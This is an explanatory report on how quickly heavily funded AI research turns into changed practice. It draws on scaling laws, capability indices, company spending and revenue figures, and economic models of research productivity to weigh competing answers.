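# How Quickly Well-Funded AI Research Changes Practice: Evidence and Base Rates

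## What it means for research to change practice

Research changes practice when people and organisations start routinely doing something that a research result made possible. In artificial intelligence, these results come from universities and, increasingly, from frontier developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable models or ones close to them. "Practice" covers how those developers build their models, which tools programmers or doctors use at work, and which rules companies and states follow.

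The results of much of this research depend on large amounts of computing power, money or staff. Governments, investors and forecasters want to know how soon working practices change when many organisations spend very large sums on the same problem. Answers range from months to decades, partly because people disagree and partly because they are timing different events.

### The stages of change

A result can pass through six stages on its way into practice:

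1. **Idea.** Someone proposes a method in a paper, a talk or an internal memo.
2. **Demonstrated result.** A team builds the thing and gets it to work, under conditions that the team chose.
3. **Routine use by AI developers.** The method becomes part of how companies ordinarily build models.
4. **Product.** Outsiders can buy it or download it.
5. **Routine use by other organisations.** Banks, hospitals and ministries rely on it for everyday work. Economists call the spread through firms, professions and households diffusion.
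6. **Norm or law.** A profession, a company or a state comes to expect the practice, restrict it or forbid it.

The order of these stages can vary. Products sometimes reach customers before developers rely on them in-house, and legislators sometimes act on a technology that hardly anyone uses yet. Most ideas never get past the first stage.

In July 2021, OpenAI published its paper on Codex, a language model it had trained on public code to write software. GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting service, had previewed a product built on Codex a few days earlier, and opened it to all programmers in June 2022. If releasing a product counts as changing practice, the change took less than a year.

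Routine use by a developer came later. Financial Express reports in *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) that Anthropic told investors its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026. That month was five years after the Codex paper, which is an upper bound on the delay because routine use must have begun earlier. The figure is the company's own count, and it doesn't measure Claude's share of all the work, since people may still decide what to build and check the results.

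The evidence is thinner for other organisations. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026. This is good evidence that these companies bought Claude, but weak evidence that they use it routinely, because $100,000 is a small bill for a company of that size and covers every use of Claude, not only programming.

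Rules have changed least. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reports that Anthropic disclosed in the same round of filings that it was considering a change to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for tracking AI risks. The change would require human review of some research and development decisions. Depending on which endpoint is used, it is defensible to say that AI changed programming in under a year, in at most five years, partly, or not yet.

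### Terms for talking about speed

Practice is what people and organisations routinely do. Drafting code with a model is a practice at a firm where ninety of a hundred engineers do it, but an experiment if only two do. No natural threshold separates experiment from practice, so surveys that use different thresholds will report different rates of adoption.

A lag is the time between two stages. From the Codex paper to general sale of the product the lag was eleven months.

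A base rate is how often, or how fast, something has happened in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. Suppose that five of twenty past techniques became standard within two years, a base rate of 25%. If large companies backed eight of the twenty, and four of the five successes were among those eight, then the base rate for techniques backed by large companies is 50%. Both rates come from the same history, so most disagreement about a base rate is about which cases belong in the reference class. People also tend to remember the techniques that succeeded, so a class assembled from memory will make change look faster and more certain than it was.

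Elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. With an elasticity of 0.3, 1% more money yields 0.3% more output, and doubling the money yields about 23% more, because 2 to the power 0.3 is roughly 1.23. If the output is the pace of research, doubling the money shortens a ten-year job to a little over eight years, compared with five years at an elasticity of 1. In practice, it is hard to hold the other inputs fixed, since a well-funded programme usually adds staff, chips and money at the same time, and the historical data seldom allow anyone to separate their effects.

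### What the capability measures measure

Arguments about the speed of AI progress often use two measures. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, which gives each model a single score. It addresses the problem that no single benchmark covers a long stretch of history, because benchmarks, the fixed sets of test problems on which developers compare models, become too easy within a few years.

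The index combines many benchmarks using a statistical model. Each AI model gets a capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope a for how sharply it separates strong AI models from weak ones. The expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))). An AI model should score 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and about 88% when a(C − D) equals 2. The fitting procedure estimates the values of C, D and a that best match all the published scores together. Two AI models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared if a chain of overlapping benchmarks connects them.

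The index's unit is arbitrary, so a gain of ten points does not translate into any particular gain in usefulness. A single number also hides a model's strengths and weaknesses. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that Claude is better at software engineering, and worse at mathematics, than its general level would suggest. The case for using one number is that scores correlate well across domains. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI has asked whether they correlate because skills generalise or because developers work to improve every benchmark score at once. If the latter, the index will overstate ability at tasks that nobody tests.

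The other yardstick is the time horizon, which the non-profit evaluator METR developed. METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human time. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a stated success rate, usually 50%. A 50% horizon of four hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours, not that the model works for four hours. The horizon at 80% success is much shorter.

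The tasks are mostly software work with a clear goal and automatic scoring. They leave out most of what fills a working week, such as vague instructions, colleagues who disagree, and systems that only one person understands. In April 2026 Epoch AI reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, which Epoch's researchers believed would take an engineer weeks. But a single success doesn't establish a horizon of weeks, because that would require a known success rate over many such tasks.

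Both yardsticks measure progress only up to the second stage, the demonstrated result. Progress on them has sped up (Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four metrics it examined in April 2026), but scores can rise whether adoption is fast, slow or absent.

### How large the present effort is

The biggest sums go into data centres. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) puts the combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and over $515 billion since January. The companies' forecasts for the full year total $720–740 billion. That is more than double the combined cost of the Manhattan Project and Apollo, adjusted for inflation, based on the totals in TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo* (2026).

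Other tallies are slightly lower. Finance.ua, in *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, cites a Financial Times figure of $207 billion for the quarter, and *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026) gives $496.7 billion for the nine months, up from $257.4 billion in the same months of 2025. The gaps are small enough to ignore here and probably come from the treatment of leased equipment. All these counts rest on quarterly company reports, which are not fully audited, and the full-year figure is a forecast. Microsoft cut its own full-year forecast by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late with capacity.

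These sums cover buildings, power and chips that mostly serve customers, so they are not a research budget. Epoch AI concluded in May 2026 that frontier developers do not yet use most of the world's AI computing power. OpenAI's accounts for 2025 are a better guide to research spending. The journalist Ed Zitron obtained them and published them in Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025*. Research and development accounted for $19.18 billion of $34 billion in total costs, according to ProPakistani's *OpenAI Suffered 8x More Losses in 2025* (2026). The accounts are audited but leaked, and Zitron states that the Financial Times verified them.

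Anthropic's revenue figures are the firmest, because the company had to file a prospectus before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025 (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, 2026). American rules require an audit of the annual figures in such a filing, but not of the interim figures, which are much larger. Revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, 2026) and $16.96 billion in the third quarter alone, with an operating loss of $567 million (The Standard).

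The net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half is a poor guide to the business, since $72.4 billion of it is an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares. Better guides to the years ahead are the $895.4 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend, almost all of it on computing, and the record $81.3 billion that it raised in its share sale (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

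OpenAI has published no such filing. According to the leaked accounts, its 2025 revenue was $13.07 billion, up from $3.7 billion. The only figures for 2026 come from unnamed people. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports $10 billion for the third quarter, on which OpenAI declined to comment. Reports of its annualised revenue, which projects a recent period over a whole year, conflict. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that it was nearing $70 billion in late September, but Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* later reported that OpenAI told investors it ended the month at about $50 billion.

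The lower figure is easier to believe. A pace of $70 billion a year means about $5.8 billion in September, which would leave only about $4.2 billion of the quarter's $10 billion for July and August together. The higher figure may use a different definition of recurring revenue. The two companies also count revenue differently, so adding their totals would be misleading and any ranking of them is uncertain.

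Training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model, is the least certain quantity of all. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) uses estimates of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4 and about 4 × 10^26, roughly nineteen times as much, for xAI's Grok 3, then the largest known training run. These outside estimates date from July 2025, before the current generation of models. The compute for a single run also understates the effort behind it. Epoch AI found that final training runs account for a minority of the compute that developers spend on research and development, and that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's total AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months.

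### Three answers

People who look at an effort of this size and ask how soon it will change practice give broadly three answers.

- Money and computing power bring change within months or a few years.
- Extra money buys little extra speed.
- Results come fast, but practice follows at the pace of organisations.

People who hold these views disagree about facts that evidence can at least partly settle. One is how much research progress responds to extra money and compute. Another is how much of the work has to happen in sequence. Berg and Ho estimate that a national project could bring the growth of training compute forward by about two years, but they caution that preparatory experiments and trial runs take time whatever the budget. A third is whether past crash programmes (efforts that spend heavily to reach a stated technical goal sooner than ordinary funding would) sped up progress or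 merely picked problems that were close to a solution. A fourth, which matters most to those who expect organisations to determine how fast practice changes, is how long a product takes to come into routine use in firms, professions and government. If AI systems now do enough of the research themselves, past rates may be a poor guide to all of this. It would then matter whether a figure like Anthropic's 90% reflects Claude only typing the code or also shortening the time to the next result.

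## The case that money and computing power move AI quickly

People who expect money to bring change within months or a few years argue that a model's performance rises predictably with the computing power that goes into it, so companies can buy progress by buying computing power. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* states the premise: "The story is dominated by scale." They don't expect spending to work at once, and the claim extends to "a few years" partly because the largest data centres take about two years to build.

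### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in text. The penalty for each prediction is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The model's loss is the average penalty. No model can bring the loss to zero, because what people write next is partly unpredictable.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute. Their formula was L(X) = (X₀/X)^α, where X is any one of the three. Later researchers added a constant for the unpredictability of text, which improved the fit, as *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) recounts. For compute, the textbook form in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) is

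L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α)

Here L∞ is the floor and A is a constant. The exponent α sets how fast the reducible loss, the part above the floor, shrinks as compute C grows.

If α is 0.05, close to the value that Kaplan and colleagues estimated for compute, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.891, a cut of about 11%. A hundred times the compute cuts it by 21%. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times as much. More recent estimates of the exponent are higher, probably in part because researchers now subtract the irreducible loss before fitting. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) lists values from 0.09 to 0.15, at which ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 19–30%.

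These returns are poor, but developers can forecast them. A developer can train a series of small models cheaply, fit the curve, and estimate the loss of a very large model before paying to train it. Few research fields offer their funders a similar forecast. However, the forecast holds only for the range of scales and the training recipe that developers have tested, and early research on scaling laws included an expensive mistake about the recipe.

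Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens. A fixed amount of compute can therefore train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. Kaplan's results favoured large models. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues then trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher. Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text and beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

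The resulting rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces Kaplan's error to extrapolation from the early part of training runs, before the models had converged. For about two years, developers who followed Kaplan's formula overpaid for the performance they got. A funder can use the scaling law to predict the gains from more compute with a given training recipe, but someone still has to find a better recipe.

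### Why a small fall in loss can matter

A tenfold increase in spending that cuts loss by only 11% can produce a much larger gain on actual tasks, because loss is an average over all tokens and most tokens are easy to predict.

A solution to a maths problem might run to a hundred tokens, one of which decides whether the answer is right. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 10%, its loss on that token is 2.30. If the probability rises to 90%, the loss falls to 0.11. Spread over a hundred tokens, the reduction is 0.022 per token, or about 1% of an average loss of 2, even though the model has gone from usually failing to usually succeeding.

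Small gains in accuracy matter more on long tasks. If a job has a hundred steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets 99% of steps right will succeed 37% of the time, while one that gets 99.5% right will succeed 61% of the time.

The formula predicts only the average loss, not which tokens will improve. Buyers of compute can therefore predict the fall in loss much better than the skills a model will gain, and they cannot use the formula to work out when a model will start to pass a particular exam or do a particular job.

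### How compute and better methods multiply

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. Higher spending explains roughly three quarters of this growth on a logarithmic scale. Training costs have risen 3.5× a year, and AI chip performance per dollar has risen about 49% a year since 2023. These two figures multiply to about 5.2×, though the periods they cover don't quite match.

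Better methods also help by raising algorithmic efficiency, which reduces the training compute needed for the same performance. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer that uses five times the compute, with methods that need only a third as much, has fifteen times the effective compute.

The second factor is much harder to measure. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given performance fell by about 3× a year, and a later recalculation gave a 95% interval of 1.5× to 64×. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16× to 60× a year for 2023–2025. Ho has since reviewed the estimates for Epoch AI, and his best guess, including post-training, is 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. Combined with 5× annual growth in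 training compute, his best guess implies that effective compute grows by 50× a year, and his interval implies a range of 10× to 250×.

MIRI's figure is high partly because it measures catch-up progress, which is the fall in the cost of reaching a level that another model has already reached. Followers can reach that level by distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities for 3% of the compute. Distillation is cheap, but only after someone has paid to train the larger model.

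Chip supply also limits how long compute can keep growing at this pace. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5× a year. If the biggest training runs grow 5× a year, their share of new chips roughly doubles every year, which can't go on for long.

### Efficiency that appears only at large scale

Multiplying the two growth rates assumes that better methods are a separate source of progress that would continue if compute stopped growing. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues are the best reason to doubt this.

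They started with a small transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, and removed improvements one at a time to see how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than 2×. All of them together, including the switch to transformers from an older design called the LSTM, cut it by 7.9×, compared with the 21.7× expected from multiplying the individual gains. Adding published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested left the total below 100×, whereas Ho's 2024 paper implied a gain of about 22,000× between 2012 and 2023.

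To find the missing gains, they trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8× at an easy loss target to 29× at a harder one. They then extrapolated to a typical large compute budget of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. At that scale, the move from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 352×, the move from Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's for 3.7×, and everything else for 2.6×. The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total gain of about 3,360×, in logarithmic terms.

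On this account, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady flow of inventions came from a couple of old ones whose benefits grew with budgets. The measured rate of progress also depends on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that recent transformers improve by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with an ordinary transformer.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the idea with an extreme toy model, C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. With A at 100 and T at 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 leaves capability at 100, while raising T to 100 instead increases it to 10,000.

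I would not rely on the exact numbers. The experiments stopped below 10^18 FLOP, and Ho objects that the conclusion requires extrapolating over about five orders of magnitude. His 2024 paper also reported negligible changes in scaling exponents in the historical record, although the historical data are poor. Causation could also run the other way, because developers who expect ever larger budgets have good reason to look for methods that suit them. Ho attributes much of the progress to better training data, which would explain why models kept improving through a year in which training compute grew little.

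If the finding is even roughly right, compute matters more, because the richest developers get the most out of a published idea. The forecast is also more fragile, because a shortage of chips or money would slow both factors in effective compute at once. A forecast that treats them as independent is therefore too confident.

### What the spending has bought since 2023

GPT-4 scored 126 on the ECI in March 2023. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, a score of 166. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The best score among models without that ability had risen by 6 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the acceleration to April 2024 and estimated growth of about 8 points a year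 before it and 15 after.

Astra is a useful test because OpenAI trained it in its largest run to date, on more than 100,000 GPUs (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to models released up to June, stood at 165.3 on the day Astra came out, so a record amount of compute produced progress at the usual rate. Optimists can see this as a successful forecast, but we would also expect it if each further year of steady progress costs several times as much as the last, apart from any diminishing returns to adding researchers.

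The time horizon has grown even faster, though its growth rate is less certain. METR (2026) found in January that the 50% horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, or about 7× a year. Its older set of tasks had given a doubling time of 165 days, or less than 5× a year, for the same period. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, so the trend steepened even though the models had not changed. *METR Time Horizons*, an independent commentary, estimates recent growth at 10× a year and predicts that it will slow once reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, takes up a large share of compute budgets.

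METR also regards time-horizon estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with its present tasks, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR may measure some models late or not at all. The series therefore provides little evidence on whether progress has continued at the same rate with the largest budgets of 2026.

Individual benchmarks have fallen fastest of all.

- **ARC-AGI-2** is a set of visual puzzles that people find fairly easy. At its launch in March 2025 the leading systems scored in single digits. Google reported 84.6% for Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026, eleven months later.
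- **FrontierMath Tier 4** consists of research-level mathematics problems. The best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025, as QbitAI recounts in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims 98%, fourteen months later.
- **ARC-AGI-3** puts models into unfamiliar interactive games. The best score was about 0.5% at its launch in March 2026, and OpenAI claims 99.9% for Astra less than six months later.

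Epoch AI reissued FrontierMath in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of its problems, and Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43, so the first and last scores come from different versions of the test. The rise from 5% to 98% is too large for the corrections to explain, but the two scores can't show exactly how much performance improved.

The adjustment to ARC-AGI-3 is more serious. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported 99.9% for a set-up that used OpenAI's own software for managing the model's memory. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that the foundation uses to compare companies, so more than a third of the headline score depends on the software around the model. The lower score is still a very large rise in half a year, but it doesn't saturate the benchmark.

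### GPT-4.5, where ten times the compute disappointed

The most awkward case for this argument is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. OpenAI aimed to use ten times as much compute as it had for GPT-4, and had to spread the training across several clusters of machines to do so. Lockwood notes in *GPT 4.5* that OpenAI charged 15 times as much for input as it did with GPT-4o, and ten times as much for output. Reviewers were underwhelmed. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer, in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that he believed OpenAI itself thought the model was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

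In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow estimated the scaling trend from Meta's eight Llama 3 models, which differ greatly in size but came out within eight months of one another, and found GPT-4.5 on the trend or slightly above it. GPT-4.5 also scored 137.6 on the ECI, about two points above the line for non-reasoning models. But it trailed OpenAI's own reasoning model o1, which had scored 142.7 two months earlier.

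The best use of the money had changed. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) illustrates this with a hypothetical developer that spends $200 million on pre-training (the long first phase of learning from text) and $2 million on post-training (the later phase that shapes how the model works on tasks). With the new reasoning methods, the developer could get the same result with only $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. OpenAI therefore put its effort into post-training a smaller model. GPT-5 came out less than six months after GPT-4.5, probably used less training compute, and scored 12 points higher.

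Defenders of the money argument can answer that OpenAI's total spending on research compute still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, much of it for the experiments that made the new methods work. They can also cite Epoch AI's September 2025 prediction that OpenAI would return to larger training runs for GPT-6, which it did. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports plans to use 400,000 GPUs for the next model.

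This is a fair defence, but it changes the claim. The original claim was that a bigger run brings a better model sooner, which GPT-4.5's results partly refuted. The new claim, that money spent somewhere in AI research brings better models, is much harder to refute and much less useful to a forecaster, who needs to know which spending will work.

Chips were also a constraint. By You's estimate, a run of 10^27 FLOP, the next step in OpenAI's old pattern of hundredfold increases, would have used about half of the company's GPUs for three months in 2025. OpenAI could sign contracts for more, but the machines took time to arrive.

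### Late entrants with deep pockets

If money buys progress, rich companies that start late or fall behind should be able to catch up. The scores in the table come from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, and the gap is the difference between a model's score and that of the best model already available at the time.

| Model | Release | ECI | Best available model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 129.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 130.0 | 1.0 |
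| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | April 2025 | 133.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 144.6 | 11.6 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | April 2026 | 152.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 158.6 | 6.0 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | August 2026 | 155.2 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | 7.3 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 146.9 | o3-pro, 147.5 | 0.6 |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | February 2026 | 152.1 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 156.2 | 4.1 |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | August 2026 | 156.2 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | 6.3 |

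xAI is the strongest single case for the argument. Elon Musk founded it in 2023, and two years later Grok 4 was level with the best models, given that the uncertainty on each score is a couple of points either way. It got there by buying compute. Epoch AI lists Grok 3 as the first model in its data to pass an estimated 10^26 FLOP, and Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 at a cost of around $500 million. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University described the approach to Transformer as an attempt to "brute force their way to a result".

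xAI didn't hold the position. Its gap reached 9 points in the spring of 2026 before narrowing again, even though the company, now SpaceXAI, has the largest known AI data centre in the world. Moonshot, a Chinese start-up with nothing on that scale, released Kimi K3 in July 2026 with a score of 157.3, about level with Grok 4.6.

Meta's record is less clear. Its models nearly matched the frontier in mid-2024 but fell far behind with Llama 4, although the company wasn't short of money or chips. Epoch AI notes that Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model in that family, used more than three times GPT-4's training compute and still did not clearly beat rivals' best models. Meta then spent about $14 billion on a stake in the data company Scale AI, hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new laboratory, and recruited heavily from competitors. Muse Spark came out a year after Llama 4 and scored 19.5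 points higher, while the frontier rose by about 14. That halved the gap, which has since stopped shrinking.

Both histories suggest that a very rich company can get to within about six months of the frontier in one or two years, but that money alone won't close the remaining gap. Catching up is also easier than leading, because a latecomer can hire people who already know what works and learn from published methods and competitors' products. These histories are also of the entrants people remember, and a fair reference class of rich latecomers would have to include Amazon. Its Nova Pro scored 123.9 in December 2024, nearly 13 points behind the best model then available, although it wasn't an all-out attempt at the frontier.

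### Do benchmarks fall because developers aim at them?

A sceptic can accept all these scores and still say that they exaggerate the speed of progress. Developers know which tests the public watches, so they collect similar problems, train on them, and release a model when its scores are good.

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found acceleration in three of four measures. Those three rely heavily on mathematics and programming, which developers target openly and where a computer can check the answers. The fourth, an index built from the WeirdML V2 benchmark, showed no acceleration. WeirdML V2 allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't concentrated on. The sceptic would predict this result, though the comparison is weak because it includes only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

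Astra's scores are uneven in a similar way. It leads on Epoch AI's mathematics index with 170, but trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reports that the model performs about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on Artificial Analysis's broad Intelligence Index. Anyone who looked only at FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 would have expected a much larger difference.

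The gains are real despite this objection. Progress on WeirdML V2 stayed steady but didn't speed up, and even steady progress is hard to explain if models improve only on the tests that developers prepare for. Astra also helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers, a task that wasn't part of any benchmark.

Money also lets developers direct research at a chosen problem. A developer with billions to spend can turn almost any checkable problem into a training target, and the benchmark record shows that models can reach such targets within about a year. That is good evidence of how fast a concentrated effort can solve a problem with a clear score, but much weaker evidence about work in which people disagree over what counts as a good result. Funders of such work should expect to wait longer than the benchmark dates suggest.

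## The case that extra money buys little extra speed

The best ECI score has risen at a steady rate while the budgets behind it multiplied. Economists who study research explain that easy improvements come first, so each further step takes more work, and growing budgets mostly keep progress from slowing down. Some steps also take the same time however much anyone spends. If the economists are right, doubling a budget cuts the time to the next result by much less than half.

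### The Jones model

The economist Charles Jones published the standard model in 1995. He wanted to explain why American economic growth had not sped up although the number of researchers had risen several times over. In the version that people now apply to AI,

new ideas per year = L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is research labour and A is the technology's current level, such as transistors per chip or algorithmic efficiency. The constant that sets the units is omitted here.

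The exponent λ (lambda) describes duplicated effort. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of ideas they produce. At λ = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers produces only 41% more ideas, because some researchers work on the same problem or wait for one another.

The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder ideas become to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, L^λ / A^β. If β is 0, a fixed group of researchers improves the technology by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the group's percentage gain halves each time the technology doubles.

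To hold the growth rate constant, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. Each doubling of research labour therefore sustains λ/β doublings of the technology, a ratio called the returns to research effort, r. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates r by counting papers. If successive doublings of efficiency take 2, 6 and 18 papers, the work triples each time and r is 0.63. If they take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, r is 1.7. Whether AI systems that did all the research would speed up their own progress also depends on r.

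A funder who wants to know what extra researchers will achieve this year needs λ. It is easily confused with r, which describes how fast research has to grow to maintain the present pace.

### Eighteen times the researchers for the same growth in chips

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb tested whether research gets harder over time. For each field, they divided the annual growth rate of a measure of progress by the number of researchers and tracked the result over decades. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers, so that rising pay would not be counted as more researchers.

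Bloom and colleagues measured progress in computer chips by the number of transistors on a chip, which had doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, growing 35% a year. They took research spending from the accounts of Intel, other chip makers and equipment suppliers. By 2014, the industry needed 18 times as many researchers as in 1971 to achieve the same percentage growth. Research productivity had fallen by 6.8% a year, halving about once a decade. They also found that research productivity had declined in farming, medicine and the American economy as a whole.

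The result depends on measuring progress in percentages. If progress were measured by the number of transistors added, chip researchers would appear to have become vastly more productive, because each doubling adds more transistors than all the earlier ones combined. But percentages suit AI reasonably well, because under the scaling laws each further cut in loss requires multiplying effective compute.

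The chip industry also had a very high r. Transistor counts grew by 35% a year while research grew by about 7%, which makes r about 5. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation of how AI investment and the economy affect each other, uses 5.2, an estimate from data on graphics chips. So a field can have a very high r and still need 18 times as many researchers to maintain the same percentage growth rate.

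### What ten times the money buys

Good estimates of λ are rare. *GATE* uses 0.4, based on Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Chess programs have an unusually full record of progress because they are rated, whereas for most fields of AI only an average growth rate is available. At λ = 0.4, ten times as many researchers make progress 10^0.4, or about 2.5, times as fast, so a ten-year job takes about four years.

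A larger budget also has to buy more research labour, and *GATE* assumes that 1% more money buys only 0.35% more labour. Multiplying 0.4 by 0.35 gives an elasticity of 0.14 for money. Ten times the budget gives 1.4 times the pace, so the ten-year job takes a little over seven years. A hundred times the budget gives 1.9 times the pace.

The effect of a larger budget is very uncertain. *GATE* considers a range in which ten times the budget raises the pace by 15% at the low end and tenfold at the high end. Stockfish is also a weak guide to a company that trains general-purpose models, because it is a single program with a single measure of success.

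Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, find a much higher elasticity for labour, 0.8. They wanted to explain why the computing power available to researchers doubled about every two years while AI papers and patents doubled only every ten. They conclude that a 1% rise in computing capital yields 0.2% more output, and a 1% rise in research labour yields 0.8% more. At that elasticity, ten times the researchers produce 6.3 times the output.

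| Estimate | What rises tenfold | Elasticity | Resulting pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GATE*, from Stockfish | Researchers | 0.4 | 2.5× |
| *GATE*, allowing for hiring | Money | 0.14 | 1.4× |
| Douglas and Verstyuk | Researchers | 0.8 | 6.3× |

The estimates differ partly because they count different things as output. Twice as many academics will write roughly twice as many papers whether or not the field moves twice as fast. Douglas and Verstyuk also test their formula against benchmark scores, but those scores grew much faster than the number of papers, doubling every two and a half to three years. Their formula fits most of the series fairly well, but this is only weak support, because any two quantities that grow exponentially will fit each other well.

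More importantly, Douglas and Verstyuk took the 0.8 figure from the share of their output that American research organisations spend on pay, not from the record of AI progress. They relied on the theory that firms in a competitive market pay for each input according to what it contributes. They also assumed that doubling labour and computing power together doubles output, which rules out duplicated effort.

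The same reasoning gives a very different answer for a frontier developer. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) starts from OpenAI's 2024 budget of $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute. After adjusting for shares granted to staff and other research costs, it puts compute at about two thirds of the total and labour at one third. Ten times the researchers with the same compute would then give about 2.2 times the pace, before any loss to duplicated work. Labour's share may be smaller still if Epoch AI's much higher estimate of OpenAI's research compute that year is right.

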